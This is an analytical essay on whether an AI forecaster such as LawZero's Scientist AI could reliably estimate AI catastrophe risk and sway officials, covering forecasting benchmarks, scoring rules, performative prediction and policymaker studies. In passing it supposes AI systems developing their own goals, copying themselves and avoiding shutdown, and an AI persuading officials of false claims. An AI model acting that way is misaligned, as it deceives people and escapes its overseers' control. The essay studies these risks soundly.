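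Suppose theory A implies a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe and theory B implies 20%, and both explain everything that has happened so far. With equal weights, the predictor would answer 10.5%. If its prior gave A a weight of 90%, it would answer 2.9%. Nobody could show from the data which answer was better. LawZero's preference for simpler theories is reasonable, but people can disagree about which theory is simpler. Those who are optimistic about AI may well disagree about this with those who aren't, so even a completely honest forecast could be easy to dispute.

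The predictor could avoid some of this dispute by reporting a separate forecast for each theory. If a restriction cut the risk from 1% to 0.2% under theory A and from 20% to 5% under theory B, supporters of both theories would have a reason to back it, although they would still disagree about how much to sacrifice for it.

### What LawZero has built so far

LawZero's July 2026 paper contains no experiments. It sets out what the data labelling must achieve but doesn't give a finished method, and it leaves testing its main assumptions to future work. In March, Fornasiere and colleagues said the work was under way and that LawZero was testing components one at a time.

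Bengio described two planned experiments to 80,000 Hours. In the first, LawZero would train small models from scratch, with fewer than 10 billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the second, it would continue training a larger existing model by the new method to see whether the model became less deceptive without becoming less capable. In early attempts, most of the freely downloadable models LawZero tried got worse at standard tests after a little further training on any data, probably because their developers had tuned them to those tests. This makes it hard to tell whether the new method reduces a model's abilities.

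Both experiments are mainly about honesty and capability. Neither would show that the predictor can forecast what a treaty would do.

LawZero has only enough money for a demonstration, so Bengio hopes the results will persuade companies, governments or philanthropists to pay for a full-scale model. Governments might therefore have to spend a lot on the predictor before they trusted it. Retraining an existing model would be much cheaper, so the first version a minister could consult might well be a retrained model. But the mathematical guarantees apply only to a predictor trained from scratch.

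## Whether forecasts of an unprecedented catastrophe can be shown to be reliable

Officials who consulted a retrained model would have to judge it mainly by its record. Forecasters have good ways to measure accuracy on ordinary questions, and AI systems now do well on such questions. It is much less clear what a good record on them would prove about forecasts of a catastrophe that has never happened.

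### Scoring a forecaster

A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave on question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

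The Brier score, where lower is better, depends on how well a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones, as well as on calibration. Suppose that 10 out of 100 companies go bankrupt in a year. A forecaster who gives every company a 10% chance of bankruptcy, the base rate, is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.09. Another gives a 40% chance to 20 struggling companies, of which 8 fail, and a 2.5% chance to the other 80, of which 2 fail. She is also perfectly calibrated, but she scores 0.0675.

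The score is much less sensitive to mistakes about rare events. On average, a wrong probability worsens a forecaster's score by the square of the error. Giving 47% to an event whose real chance is 50% worsens the score by 0.0009, while giving 0.3% to an event whose real chance is 3% worsens it by only 0.0007. A government would care far more about the second mistake, since it could make a serious danger look negligible.

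### How well AI systems forecast now

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. Half of the score comes from questions that software generates from data such as share prices and records of armed conflict. The other half comes from prediction markets and forecasting sites, whose questions more often concern one-off events.

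In October 2025, the best AI model had a worse Brier score than superforecasters (0.101 against 0.081), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, which projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. AI seems to have caught up sooner. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from xAI, Google DeepMind and Cassi AI were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions, which no AI had done before.

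The human side of this comparison is weak. The superforecasters last took part in 2024 and answered different questions, so the Institute has to adjust for difficulty. *The copier line*, an independent analysis of the data, notes that the superforecasters' market score rests on only 57 resolved questions. Samples this small are noisy. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites an estimate that a clearly worse forecaster would beat a perfect one 24% of the time over 50 questions. A superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that if enough AI systems enter, one will eventually pass by chance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer. The Institute plans to bring the superforecasters back in autumn 2026.

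Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem by having people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters, the Pros, by mid-2027. Its tournament that spring had 173 bots and 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten Pros answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots did not see their forecasts. Metaculus then compared the Pros as a team with a team of the best bots, on a scale where zero means equal accuracy. The bots scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 in the previous comparison, in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, nine of the ten Pros still finished above every bot.

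In September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. One question was whether an American state or an EU country would restrict data-centre development. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, calls such wins "exhibition results" rather than strict head-to-head tests. But the evidence from several contests now suggests that the best AI systems are roughly as good as the best people at predicting events a few weeks or months ahead.

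None of these systems is Scientist AI. Cassi's system, for example, writes its own search queries and combines the answers of several language models. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by Metaculus, reports that one system's Brier score became 3.6 times worse when researchers removed its search tools in a live test. A predictor that could not search for itself would need someone to keep supplying it with news.

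Testing a new AI predictor on past events gives officials a quick result but can make the AI look more accurate than it is, according to the review, because it may have read about the outcomes during training or may find them in search results with the wrong dates. Telling the AI to ignore what it knows does not work. One experiment found a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to pretend that they didn't know the outcome. A fair test on past events needs a predictor whose training data stop before those events. Otherwise, the public has to wait to see whether its forecasts of future events come true.

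### From ordinary questions to a catastrophe

Even on ordinary questions, it takes many forecasts to check small probabilities. Suppose a predictor gives 1% to each of 100 unrelated events, but understates the risk threefold, so that each really has a 3% chance. The probability that at most one of them happens is

0.97¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.03 × 0.97⁹⁹ ≈ 0.19

This predictor would therefore have about a 19% chance of a record that looks at least as good as its forecasts implied. A calibrated predictor would have about a 74% chance of seeing at most one event, so a record like this is only weak evidence of calibration.

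More forecasts would make errors easier to detect. If events given a 1% chance actually had a 3% chance, about 30 out of 1,000 would happen instead of 10, a difference that luck would rarely explain. But this calculation only works if the events are unrelated, and a forecaster with one wrong idea about AI might get hundreds of questions about AI wrong together.

A bigger problem is that a forecaster may be good at one kind of question and bad at another. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, has acknowledged that his forecasting tournaments were not meant to measure extreme risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain that the research aimed to help intelligence analysts and therefore needed questions whose answers would soon be known. The tournaments rewarded people for predicting events without raising many false alarms. Someone watching for a catastrophe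 might accept many false alarms to avoid missing it, and would do badly in such a tournament.

Habits that help with short-run questions may do harm on longer ones. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) gives the example of assuming that things will change more slowly than you think, which usually works for the next three months but might fail badly over 20 years. The prompt for Metaculus's own bots includes the advice that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo". A bot could top a leaderboard by following that advice and then apply it to AI, where the status quo may not last.

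According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for instance, they gave only a 5% chance that an AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, that year. Some experts think these failures amount to a single piece of bad luck, because AI's abilities tend to improve together. Others think the usual method, which starts from historical frequencies and adjusts them slightly, does not suit AI. Either explanation is a reason to report forecasters' records on AI questions separately from their records on elections and share prices.

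There is little direct evidence about long-range forecasts. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) scored 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts made in 1988 and 1997. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. So forecasters can show skill over decades on some questions but not on others that look similar. On extinction, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found almost no correlation between people's short-run accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and how dangerous they thought the long-run risks were. If people's short-run accuracy doesn't show whom to believe about extinction, an AI's might not either.

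### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who are sceptical of extreme AI risk, think that governments should not use probabilities of human extinction from AI. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology) argues that the state in a democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that relies on a probability must therefore be able to justify it. They see three ways to justify a probability and think that none works for extinction from AI.

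A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, as an insurer does with car accidents. But there are no past cases like extinction by AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual substitutes, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether people could lose control of a superintelligence. A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a trusted theory. Astronomers do this with asteroids, using thousands of small impacts and the physics of large ones, but nobody has a theory like that for AI. That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

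They also deny that a good record could make this judgement trustworthy. If someone who had called many elections correctly announced that aliens would land within a year, nobody should believe them. They add that a record would not reveal a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. In their thought experiment, forecaster F always gives the true probability. Forecaster G does the same, except that G never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. A judge would need about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that F would score better on the Brier score, or a hundred million on the logarithmic score, another common measure.

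The statistical problem is smaller than these numbers suggest. In the thought experiment, F and G answer different questions, so luck on everyday questions hides the tiny difference between them. If they answered the same questions and the judge compared only those on which G answered 1%, about a thousand such questions would be enough to tell them apart with either score. Gross exaggeration would take even fewer questions to detect. If a forecaster gave 1% to 300 unrelated events and none of them happened, the forecasts would probably be too high, because if each event really had a 1% chance, at least one would happen 95% of the time.

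Someone would have to assess forecasts of rare events separately, because forecasters might rank higher on a leaderboard if they never give very low probabilities. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, 38% of the winning bots in Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament kept their forecasts within a minimum and a maximum, and winners who did so tended to score higher, probably because one confident mistake can wipe out a season's gains. If a bot never went below 1%, an official couldn't tell whether its 1% forecast of extinction meant 1% or something much lower.

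The objection about aliens is harder to answer. A predictor could prove itself on thousands of rare bankruptcies, storms and coups, but a sceptic could still deny that this shows it can forecast anything about superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves suggest a partial solution. They think forecasts of AI milestones, such as scores on well-designed tests, are useful because forecasters can build up a relevant record. Officials could therefore break the catastrophe into steps and test the predictor's forecasts of the earlier ones.

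Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, sets out one such breakdown, for readers to fill in with their own numbers:

risk = P_A × (1 − (1 − P_B) × (1 − P_C)) × (1 − P_D)

The risk estimate depends on four claims. A is a precondition for the danger. B and C are two ways the danger could then arise, one of which is that an AI develops goals of its own. D is that society's existing defences hold. With invented values of 50% for A, 20% each for B and C, and 80% for D, the risk is 3.6%. Raising D to 98% lowers the risk to 0.36%. A forecaster might earn trust on A, B and C by correctly predicting what new systems will do in tests. But D is about whether society can withstand an AI more capable than any so far, so it perhaps has the least evidence behind it, and changing its value can change the estimate tenfold.

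### Replies to the objection

One reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their claim that restricting AI would make things worse. Narayanan and Kapoor think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit freedom, and they want policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. The reader would also ask for policies that help if the risk is high. A restriction on agents might help if the risk is high but not if it is negligible.

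Another reply is that vague warnings are even harder to check than numbers. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at Metaculus, argues that probabilities let people see who has consistently been right about AI progress. No outcome could prove "there is a serious risk" wrong, but people can check a forecaster's probabilities for what AI will do next year, even if they can't check the same forecaster's probability of extinction.

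Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author is much more worried about AI, expresses some sympathy for the objection. It compares scientific standards to a court's rules of evidence, which exclude some true information but protect people from worse mistakes. Its author fears that governments that relaxed these standards would be more likely to ban vaccines than to pass good AI laws. But the same caution could be fatal if AI changes faster than scientists can study it. METR, which tests AI systems, found in a trial that early 2025 AI tools slowed programmers down. When it tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, some participants dropped out because they did not want to risk working without AI. The author still hopes that scientists will agree in time, partly by watching whose predictions come true. A predictor with a public record could speed that up without anyone having to treat its estimate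 of extinction risk as established science.

Officials could also ask forecasters to report how much evidence there is for a catastrophe and how much there is against it, rather than only a single probability, as Lohn (2026) proposes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*. He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. You know that at least one of the six sides has a star and that at most four do. Someone who has to give one probability might say a third, but that number doesn't show that three sides are unseen. Lohn notes that in one study, the concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 25% and the sceptical group put it at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. Knowing how much of that gap came from ignorance would help a minister decide whether to pay for more research or act now.

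### Precaution without a number

Bengio thinks that governments should act even though the probability of catastrophe is unknown. He told Canadian MPs that "Nobody has a crystal ball" and that public policy should still make sure to avoid the catastrophic cases (openparliament.ca). In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), he argued that applying decision theory under uncertainty leads to the precautionary principle of avoiding a possible disaster without waiting for proof. He told 80,000 Hours that even a 1% chance of something going "really, really bad" is unacceptable to him.

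This argument still needs a rough estimate of probability. The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues similarly in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. That justifies precaution only if the failure is too probable to ignore. Otherwise, any imaginable disaster would justify any sacrifice, which is the mistake known as Pascal's wager. Bengio answers this charge by pointing out that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are not tiny. *ASI existential risk* quotes him as once arriving at about 20%, though he now declines to name a figure.

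Precaution lowers the standard a forecast has to meet. Suppose a catastrophe would do a thousand times as much harm as a restriction. By the cost-benefit rule, the restriction is worth having if it cuts the risk by more than 0.1 percentage points. A government following this rule would make the same decision whether the risk was 3% or 30%, as long as the restriction removed a reasonable share of it. A forecast would change that decision only if the government had thought the risk was closer to one in a million. Checking that a predictor is right to within a factor of ten is much easier than checking that it is exactly right, although the doubts about unprecedented events apply to both.

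A government would need more from forecasts to choose between policies. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI would increase the risk of extinction, while Bengio thinks that carrying on as now is too dangerous. If both might be right, precaution does not favour either side. The government would need to know whether a particular restriction lowers the risk at all, and whether a different one lowers it more.

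### When a warning changes the outcome

A government that acts on a forecast may make it wrong. Reboot's *The future is constructed not predicted* discusses this in connection with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of dangerous AI development, whose authors said they hoped it would not come true. Sometimes the effect of acting on a forecast is so strong that no forecast could be right.

Suppose governments will restrict AI agents only if a predictor publishes a probability of catastrophe of 10% or more, and that restrictions would cut the risk from 30% to 5%. Any forecast of 10% or more then lowers the real risk to 5%, and any lower forecast leaves it at 30%, so no published number can be correct, however intelligent or honest the predictor is.

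Bengio's remedy is to ask what would happen if the system gave a particular answer. This would expose the problem but not solve it, because giving any answer would change the risk and make the answer wrong. Training the predictor to get the best expected Brier score would not solve it either. The predictor would publish 10%, even though it would predict a real risk of 5% after publication, because every other number would score worse. LawZero's training method removes the incentive to publish such a number, but it cannot make the forecast correct, because no correct number exists.

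The sudden jump at 10% causes the problem. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a correct public forecast exists if people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast. Suppose governments tightened the rules gradually, so that each percentage point in the forecast removed one point from an original risk of 30%. A forecast of 15% would then be correct. But a minister might mistake it for the risk of doing nothing, which would still be 30%.

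A forecaster can sometimes find such a number by trial and error. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) showed that repeatedly retraining a model on the results of its own predictions will settle on a stable answer if people's reactions are weak and smooth enough. In the example with the jump, the forecast would keep swinging between 5% and 30%. Repeated attempts may also be impossible, because a catastrophe might leave no one to make another forecast. *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) proposed scoring rules that reward forecasts close to a self-consistent number, but these work only for yes-or-no questions and only if the forecast's influence is limited.

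The predictor could avoid the problem by publishing two conditional forecasts, a 30% chance of catastrophe without the restriction and a 5% chance with it. Governments' choice would decide only which forecast applies, so both could be correct. This assumes that publication affects the risk only by changing whether governments restrict agents. If it also frightened companies into being more careful, the 30% would be too high unless the predictor had accounted for that.

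### The branch not taken

Nobody could ever score both forecasts. If governments restricted agents and no catastrophe followed, that would be weak evidence for the 5% forecast and no evidence about the 30% forecast for unrestricted agents. A predictor that had put the unrestricted risk at 60%, or 1%, would have the same record. The minister would never find out whether the restrictions had cut the risk by 25 points.

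Anyone who exaggerated the risk to frighten governments would probably not be caught. If governments acted on the warning, nobody would learn whether the catastrophe would have happened without the restrictions. If they ignored it and nothing happened, that would not prove much either, because a 30% forecast implies a 70% chance that nothing will happen. The predictor's record on this question could not show that it was honest, which is a strong reason to want evidence of honesty from how developers trained it.

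The scenario without intervention is also hard to define. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that companies already try to make their AI controllable, because customers want products that do what they ask. There is no natural baseline in which AI improves and nobody works on safety. To be useful, a pair of forecasts would have to compare outcomes under a specific law with outcomes under the specific rules that would otherwise apply.

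Outsiders could at least test whether a predictor is good at conditional questions. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts there expect gradual improvement but think the systems are still behind the best people. The Institute is now testing them on Freeciv, a free strategy game based on *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it out many times, so they can see what happens after each choice.

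Drug trials offer a more realistic test. They also show researchers what happens both with and without an intervention, because some patients get the drug and others don't. A predictor could forecast the results of hundreds of trials before anyone knew them. Regional laws would be a less tidy test but closer to politics, since some places adopt a rule and similar places don't. A predictor that did well on all of these tests would have earned some trust in its forecasts about cause and effect. But researchers couldn't check a forecast about a worldwide restriction on AI agents in the same way, because there would be no unrestricted world to compare it with.

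## Whether officials act on forecasts they have reason to believe

Even if a predictor passes every test that outsiders can devise, its forecasts have to reach officials, change what they believe and change what their governments do. Researchers have studied all three steps, but the policies in their experiments were much cheaper than restricting AI agents would be.

### Accurate forecasts that hardly anyone used

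American intelligence agencies have built accurate forecasting systems and then neglected them. In 2010 they opened a prediction market on their classified network. Participants traded options on world events, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear weapon by a certain date, and the price of an option served as the event's probability. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts, which were more accurate than those in ordinary intelligence reports.

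Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew about the intelligence agencies' forecasting programmes. One estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited the prediction market. The National Intelligence Council took responsibility for putting the forecasts to use, then returned that responsibility to IARPA, the agencies' research arm. IARPA's leaders decided that their job was to develop new methods rather than run finished ones, and funding ended in 2020.

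IARPA also funded the forecasting tournament that Tetlock's team won with the help of superforecasters, whose forecasts were more accurate than the market's. The agencies circulated the team's training materials, but none of the interviewees knew of any attempt to include the team's forecasts in a finished report.

When Samotin and colleagues asked how such programmes could become permanent, 60% of the interviewees pointed to bureaucratic politics as an obstacle. Analysts who have built careers on knowing a region well have little reason to promote a tool that makes their expertise count for less. Officials' having little interest in probabilities came up as a problem in 56% of interviews, and people not knowing how accurate the forecasts were came up in 48%.

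A better public record would help with only the last of these. An AI predictor might make the first worse, since the market's forecasters were colleagues. It might do better on the second, because officials could ask it what would happen under each policy, while the market mostly gave them the probability of an event.

The interviews show why analysts didn't cite a tool in routine reports. A minister would see a famous predictor's forecast of catastrophe in the news, without analysts having to pass it on. But someone in government would still have to turn it into advice, and good forecasts alone don't seem to make governments assign anyone that job. Four years after the market lost its funding, *Collaborative Intelligence* (Turan, Hickman and Barrett, 2024) was still proposing that the American government use crowd forecasting for national security.

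### How far officials change their minds

A simple model of learning treats a new belief as a compromise between the old belief and the evidence:

new belief = old belief + k × (evidence − old belief)

The weight k is between 0 and 1. For an ideal reasoner it depends on how uncertain the old belief and the evidence are:

k = v²(old) / (v²(old) + v²(evidence))

v² is the variance, a measure of uncertainty, so more precise evidence gets more weight. As a rough illustration, if a minister put the risk of catastrophe at 1%, a predictor said 5% and k was 0.25, the minister would raise that estimate to 2%.

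The most relevant measurement comes from *COP21 Climate Negotiators’ Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, in which Bosetti, Weber and colleagues tested 217 policymakers, more than half of them negotiators, at the 2015 Paris climate conference (COP21). Each policymaker gave probabilities for four ranges of global warming by 2100. They then saw what the main climate models predicted for one path of emissions, and gave new probabilities assuming that emissions followed that path. Only 19% adopted the models' forecasts almost exactly. Another 61% moved towards them, and 18% didn't move. Overall, the policymakers gave the models less weight than their own earlier beliefs, so k was below a half.

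A group of 140 MBA students started with beliefs similar to the policymakers' but ended up closer to the models. The policymakers were more confident in their original answers, which may have made them more stubborn. The negotiators stayed further from the models than the other policymakers, perhaps because they were reluctant to contradict their country's position. An official negotiating a treaty on AI agents would be under the same pressure.

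Bosetti and colleagues could not rule out that some policymakers also mixed into their answers their own views about whether emissions would follow the given path. Officials could misread a predictor's conditional forecasts in the same way. A minister who was told that a restriction would cut the risk from 3% to 0.5%, but doubted that anyone would obey it, might mentally raise the second figure even if the predictor had already allowed for cheating. Officials may also struggle with probabilities in general. In their first answers, only 18% of the policymakers gave four numbers that added up to 100%.

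Policymakers' views ended up closer to the forecasts when they saw each model's prediction as a separate dot as well as the overall range. If the same is true of AI, separate forecasts from several independently built predictors might persuade officials more than a single average would, provided the forecasts broadly agreed.

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) studied 400 people connected with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, about a fifth of whom were policymakers. In one part of the experiment, they asked people how much a programme such as free school meals would raise school enrolment, then showed them hypothetical results that were better or worse than they had guessed. People changed their minds more when the results were better, and they paid too little attention to how precise the results were. Together, these biases could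 lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% larger than an ideal reasoner would, with a margin of error 31% narrower.

The policymakers were no more biased than the researchers, but they started out more certain despite knowing less about the programmes. If the bias towards good news carries over to AI, officials might give too little weight to a forecast that agents are dangerous and too much to a forecast that a restriction would work well. This is a guess, because the experiment was about the benefits of development programmes rather than dangers.

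Vivalt and Coville also found that people took better account of precision when they saw sample sizes instead of confidence intervals. A predictor's developers might therefore do better to tell officials that, of the 1,000 events it gave a 10% chance, 97 happened, than to give them a statistical measure of its calibration.

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) found that Brazilian local officials were fairly open to evidence. The researchers asked 764 officials, mostly mayors, how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality, then showed some of them the result of a trial. On average, those shown the result moved their estimates part of the way towards it, and further when the trial was larger. About a quarter didn't change their estimates. There was little sign that officials dismissed results they disliked. But the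 experiment measured their beliefs only minutes later, and they may since have forgotten or reconsidered what they read.

Officials don't always care about the qualities that make evidence useful for choosing policies. Nakajima (2021) offered American education officials a choice of studies. They preferred large studies and studies from places like their own, but had no preference for experiments over observational studies. Officials who overlook that difference may also confuse a forecast of what a restriction would cause with a forecast of what tends to happen in countries that restrict AI.

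Politicians are more likely to misread evidence when it conflicts with their political views. In 2014, researchers emailed all 2,445 city councillors in Denmark, and 954 took part. Some saw invented figures on parents' satisfaction with two schools, which worked out at 84% for one and 75% for the other. Others saw similar figures for road maintenance. When the schools or road contractors had neutral names, about three-quarters of the councillors correctly picked the better one. When the researchers called one public and the other private, councillors whose political views fitted the figures were right 84% to 98% of the time, while those whose views conflicted with them most were right 38% to 61% of the time.

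Showing councillors more evidence didn't reduce their disagreement. In a third experiment, about medical rehabilitation, they saw one, three or five sets of figures that all favoured the same provider. When the private provider did better, the gap between councillors who liked the result and those who didn't was 28 percentage points with one set and 50 with five. The result was less clear when the public provider did better. If this pattern holds for AI, a predictor that published thousands of forecasts could deepen existing divisions in a parliament.

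The mayors were probably more open-minded than the councillors because a trial of a children's programme doesn't threaten anyone's ideology. So how officials treat forecasts about AI may depend on whether restrictions become a party issue before the predictor is ready. A minister would have some protection against mistakes because staff can check the arithmetic, whereas the councillors worked out percentages alone in an online survey.

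### Informed people who still disagree

These experiments were brief, and officials might agree with a forecast if they had longer to think about it. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice given people much more time. In the summer of 2022, its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together superforecasters and experts on dangers such as AI and pandemics. They exchanged arguments and could earn money for persuading one another. According to Longterm Wiki, the experts put the probability of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the superforecasters put it at 9%. Few people in either group changed their minds.

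The tournament suggests that a good record may not win trust. The superforecasters had made hundreds of accurate forecasts about events in the near future, which is the kind of record a predictor would have. The experts knew this and still didn't adopt the superforecasters' estimates. They may have been right not to, since accuracy on short-run questions is weak evidence of accuracy about extinction. But officials who didn't like a predictor's forecast could give the same reason for ignoring it.

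In April and May 2023, the Institute tried again with an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. After two months of reading and debate, the worried group had lowered its median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics had raised theirs from 0.1% to 0.12%, which left the two estimates more than 160-fold apart. Rosenberg (2025), in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, treats the project as a test of the limits of this method.

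The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether an organisation such as METR would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Averaging over both possible answers, they expected this question to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point, though a surprising answer would move people further. This suggests that a forecaster could be right about most of the intermediate steps to a catastrophe without getting the two sides to agree.

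The sceptics and the worried group disagreed less about the distant future. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) emphasises that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would have severe effects on humanity in that time, such as a collapse in population, against 40% for the worried group. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon the danger would come, and a forecaster's record on AI milestones would be relevant to that.

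The Institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed strongly, and most had thought about AI for a long time. A minister with no settled opinion should be easier to persuade. The two groups had no forecaster they both trusted, so the project shows how little their arguments achieved without one.

### Hours of conversation

In Bengio's experience, hours of conversation change minds when newspaper articles don't, which seems to contradict the Institute's results. He says a minority of people understand the danger quickly, but most need a long dialogue about their preconceptions. He told 80,000 Hours that a short message only catches people's attention if it is about things they already worry about, such as jobs and children. He fears this could lead to laws that address those problems but not the more serious ones.

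Both could be right, because the Institute's sceptics had already heard the arguments and rejected them, while many of the officials Bengio meets have never considered them. But his evidence is much weaker. Nobody has compared the officials he talks to with similar officials who didn't talk to him, and those who give him several hours are probably more open to persuasion than those who don't. He also doesn't say how many of the officials he met later supported a restriction.

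Wiblin mentioned an experiment that partly supports his view. Researchers gave people various essays about the difficulty of controlling AI, and the essays were all about equally persuasive to those who read them. If spending time thinking about the problem changes minds, a predictor that could answer questions for as long as people had them might help, though officials would still have to make time to use it.

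Bengio had heard arguments that AI could be dangerous for over a decade and read a book on the subject in 2019, but he assumed the danger was far off and wanted to feel good about his work. He changed his mind after ChatGPT came out, and credits the change more to his love for his children than to any argument. He says that for most people reason alone is too weak to overcome an opposing emotion. If so, even an accurate forecast might not be enough to persuade them.

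### Whether it matters that the forecaster is an AI

There is little direct evidence on how officials treat advice from an AI. They might distrust a system they can't understand, as people often distrust complicated scientific models. Prediction markets are similarly opaque, because they produce a number without explaining it, but only 2 of the 25 people Samotin and colleagues interviewed suggested that this was a major reason the agencies neglected their forecasts. The interviewees already knew how the programmes worked, so officials in general might be more suspicious. Officials might also trust a crowd of colleagues more than a neural network.

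An AI that gives reasons might seem less opaque, but an official convinced by its argument has to wonder whether the argument was sound or the AI was just good at persuading people. Being convinced is evidence for a claim only if the AI is more likely to convince people when its claims are true than when they are false.

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, an official initially gives a claim a 3% chance of being true. If an AI can convince 90% of officials when such claims are true and 80% when they are false, being convinced should raise the official's estimate only to about 3.4%. If it can convince only 9% when they are false, the estimate should rise to about 24%. So an official who knows that AI can argue well for anything should give its arguments less weight, even when they seem overwhelming.

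For the same reason, a more eloquent predictor would not necessarily be more useful. Officials would need evidence that it couldn't easily persuade them of something false. Scientist AI's developers could provide some evidence by having the Explainer argue for claims known to be false, having the predictor assess them, and publishing the results. An official could then rely on the probability and use the arguments to decide what to ask next. A government could also have its own scientists look for the best case against a forecast, although they might not be able to match an AI's arguments.

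### From belief to policy

Hjort and colleagues' second experiment is the best evidence that information can change what governments do. They invited a random half of 1,818 Brazilian mayors at a convention to a 45-minute talk on research showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. The mayors who attended left with a printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their municipalities were sending such letters. Of the municipalities whose mayors had not been invited, 32% were. Attending the talk raised the probability by 10 percentage points.

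That is a large effect for a 45-minute talk, but only 38% of the invited mayors went. Assuming that an invitation made no difference to mayors who stayed away, inviting a mayor raised the probability of adoption by only about 4 points. The talk also didn't lead most attendees to adopt the policy. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that the talk might have worked by reminding mayors that taxes were a problem, and that a simple recommendation with no research behind it might have done as well. If so, a respected person could have the same effect on a government as a forecaster with a long record.

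Reminder letters are also very different from a restriction on AI agents. They are cheap, one mayor can order them, and they bring in money. Hjort and colleagues leave open whether information would be enough to get expensive or difficult policies adopted. In terms of the cost-benefit rule, mayors learned from the talk about the benefit of a policy whose cost was close to zero. A restriction on agents could cost a country billions and would have to survive lobbying, elections and objections from its own defence ministry. Even a minister who fully accepted a forecast might be unable to get the restriction adopted.

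Governments can also announce policies that their own officials don't expect to succeed. The median policymaker in the Paris experiment thought warming had only an 8% chance of staying below 2°C, yet the conference ended in an agreement to keep it "well below 2°C". A forecast of an AI catastrophe might produce an ambitious declaration that doesn't restrict AI agents.

It is hard to tell what officials believe from what they do. Bengio argues that even a 10% chance of AI that can compete with humans should alarm politicians, and he takes their inaction as a sign that they haven't grasped how serious the situation is. Some probably haven't, and a predictor might help them. Others may have grasped it but see no point in acting alone. The Brazilian mayors did not face this problem, because reminder letters raise a town's tax revenue whatever its neighbours do.

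## Whether shared knowledge of the danger stops a race between rival states

A government that restricts AI agents could lose a great deal if its rival doesn't do the same. Even if both governments believe the same forecast of catastrophe, each still has to guess how the other will respond to it.

### A game between two states

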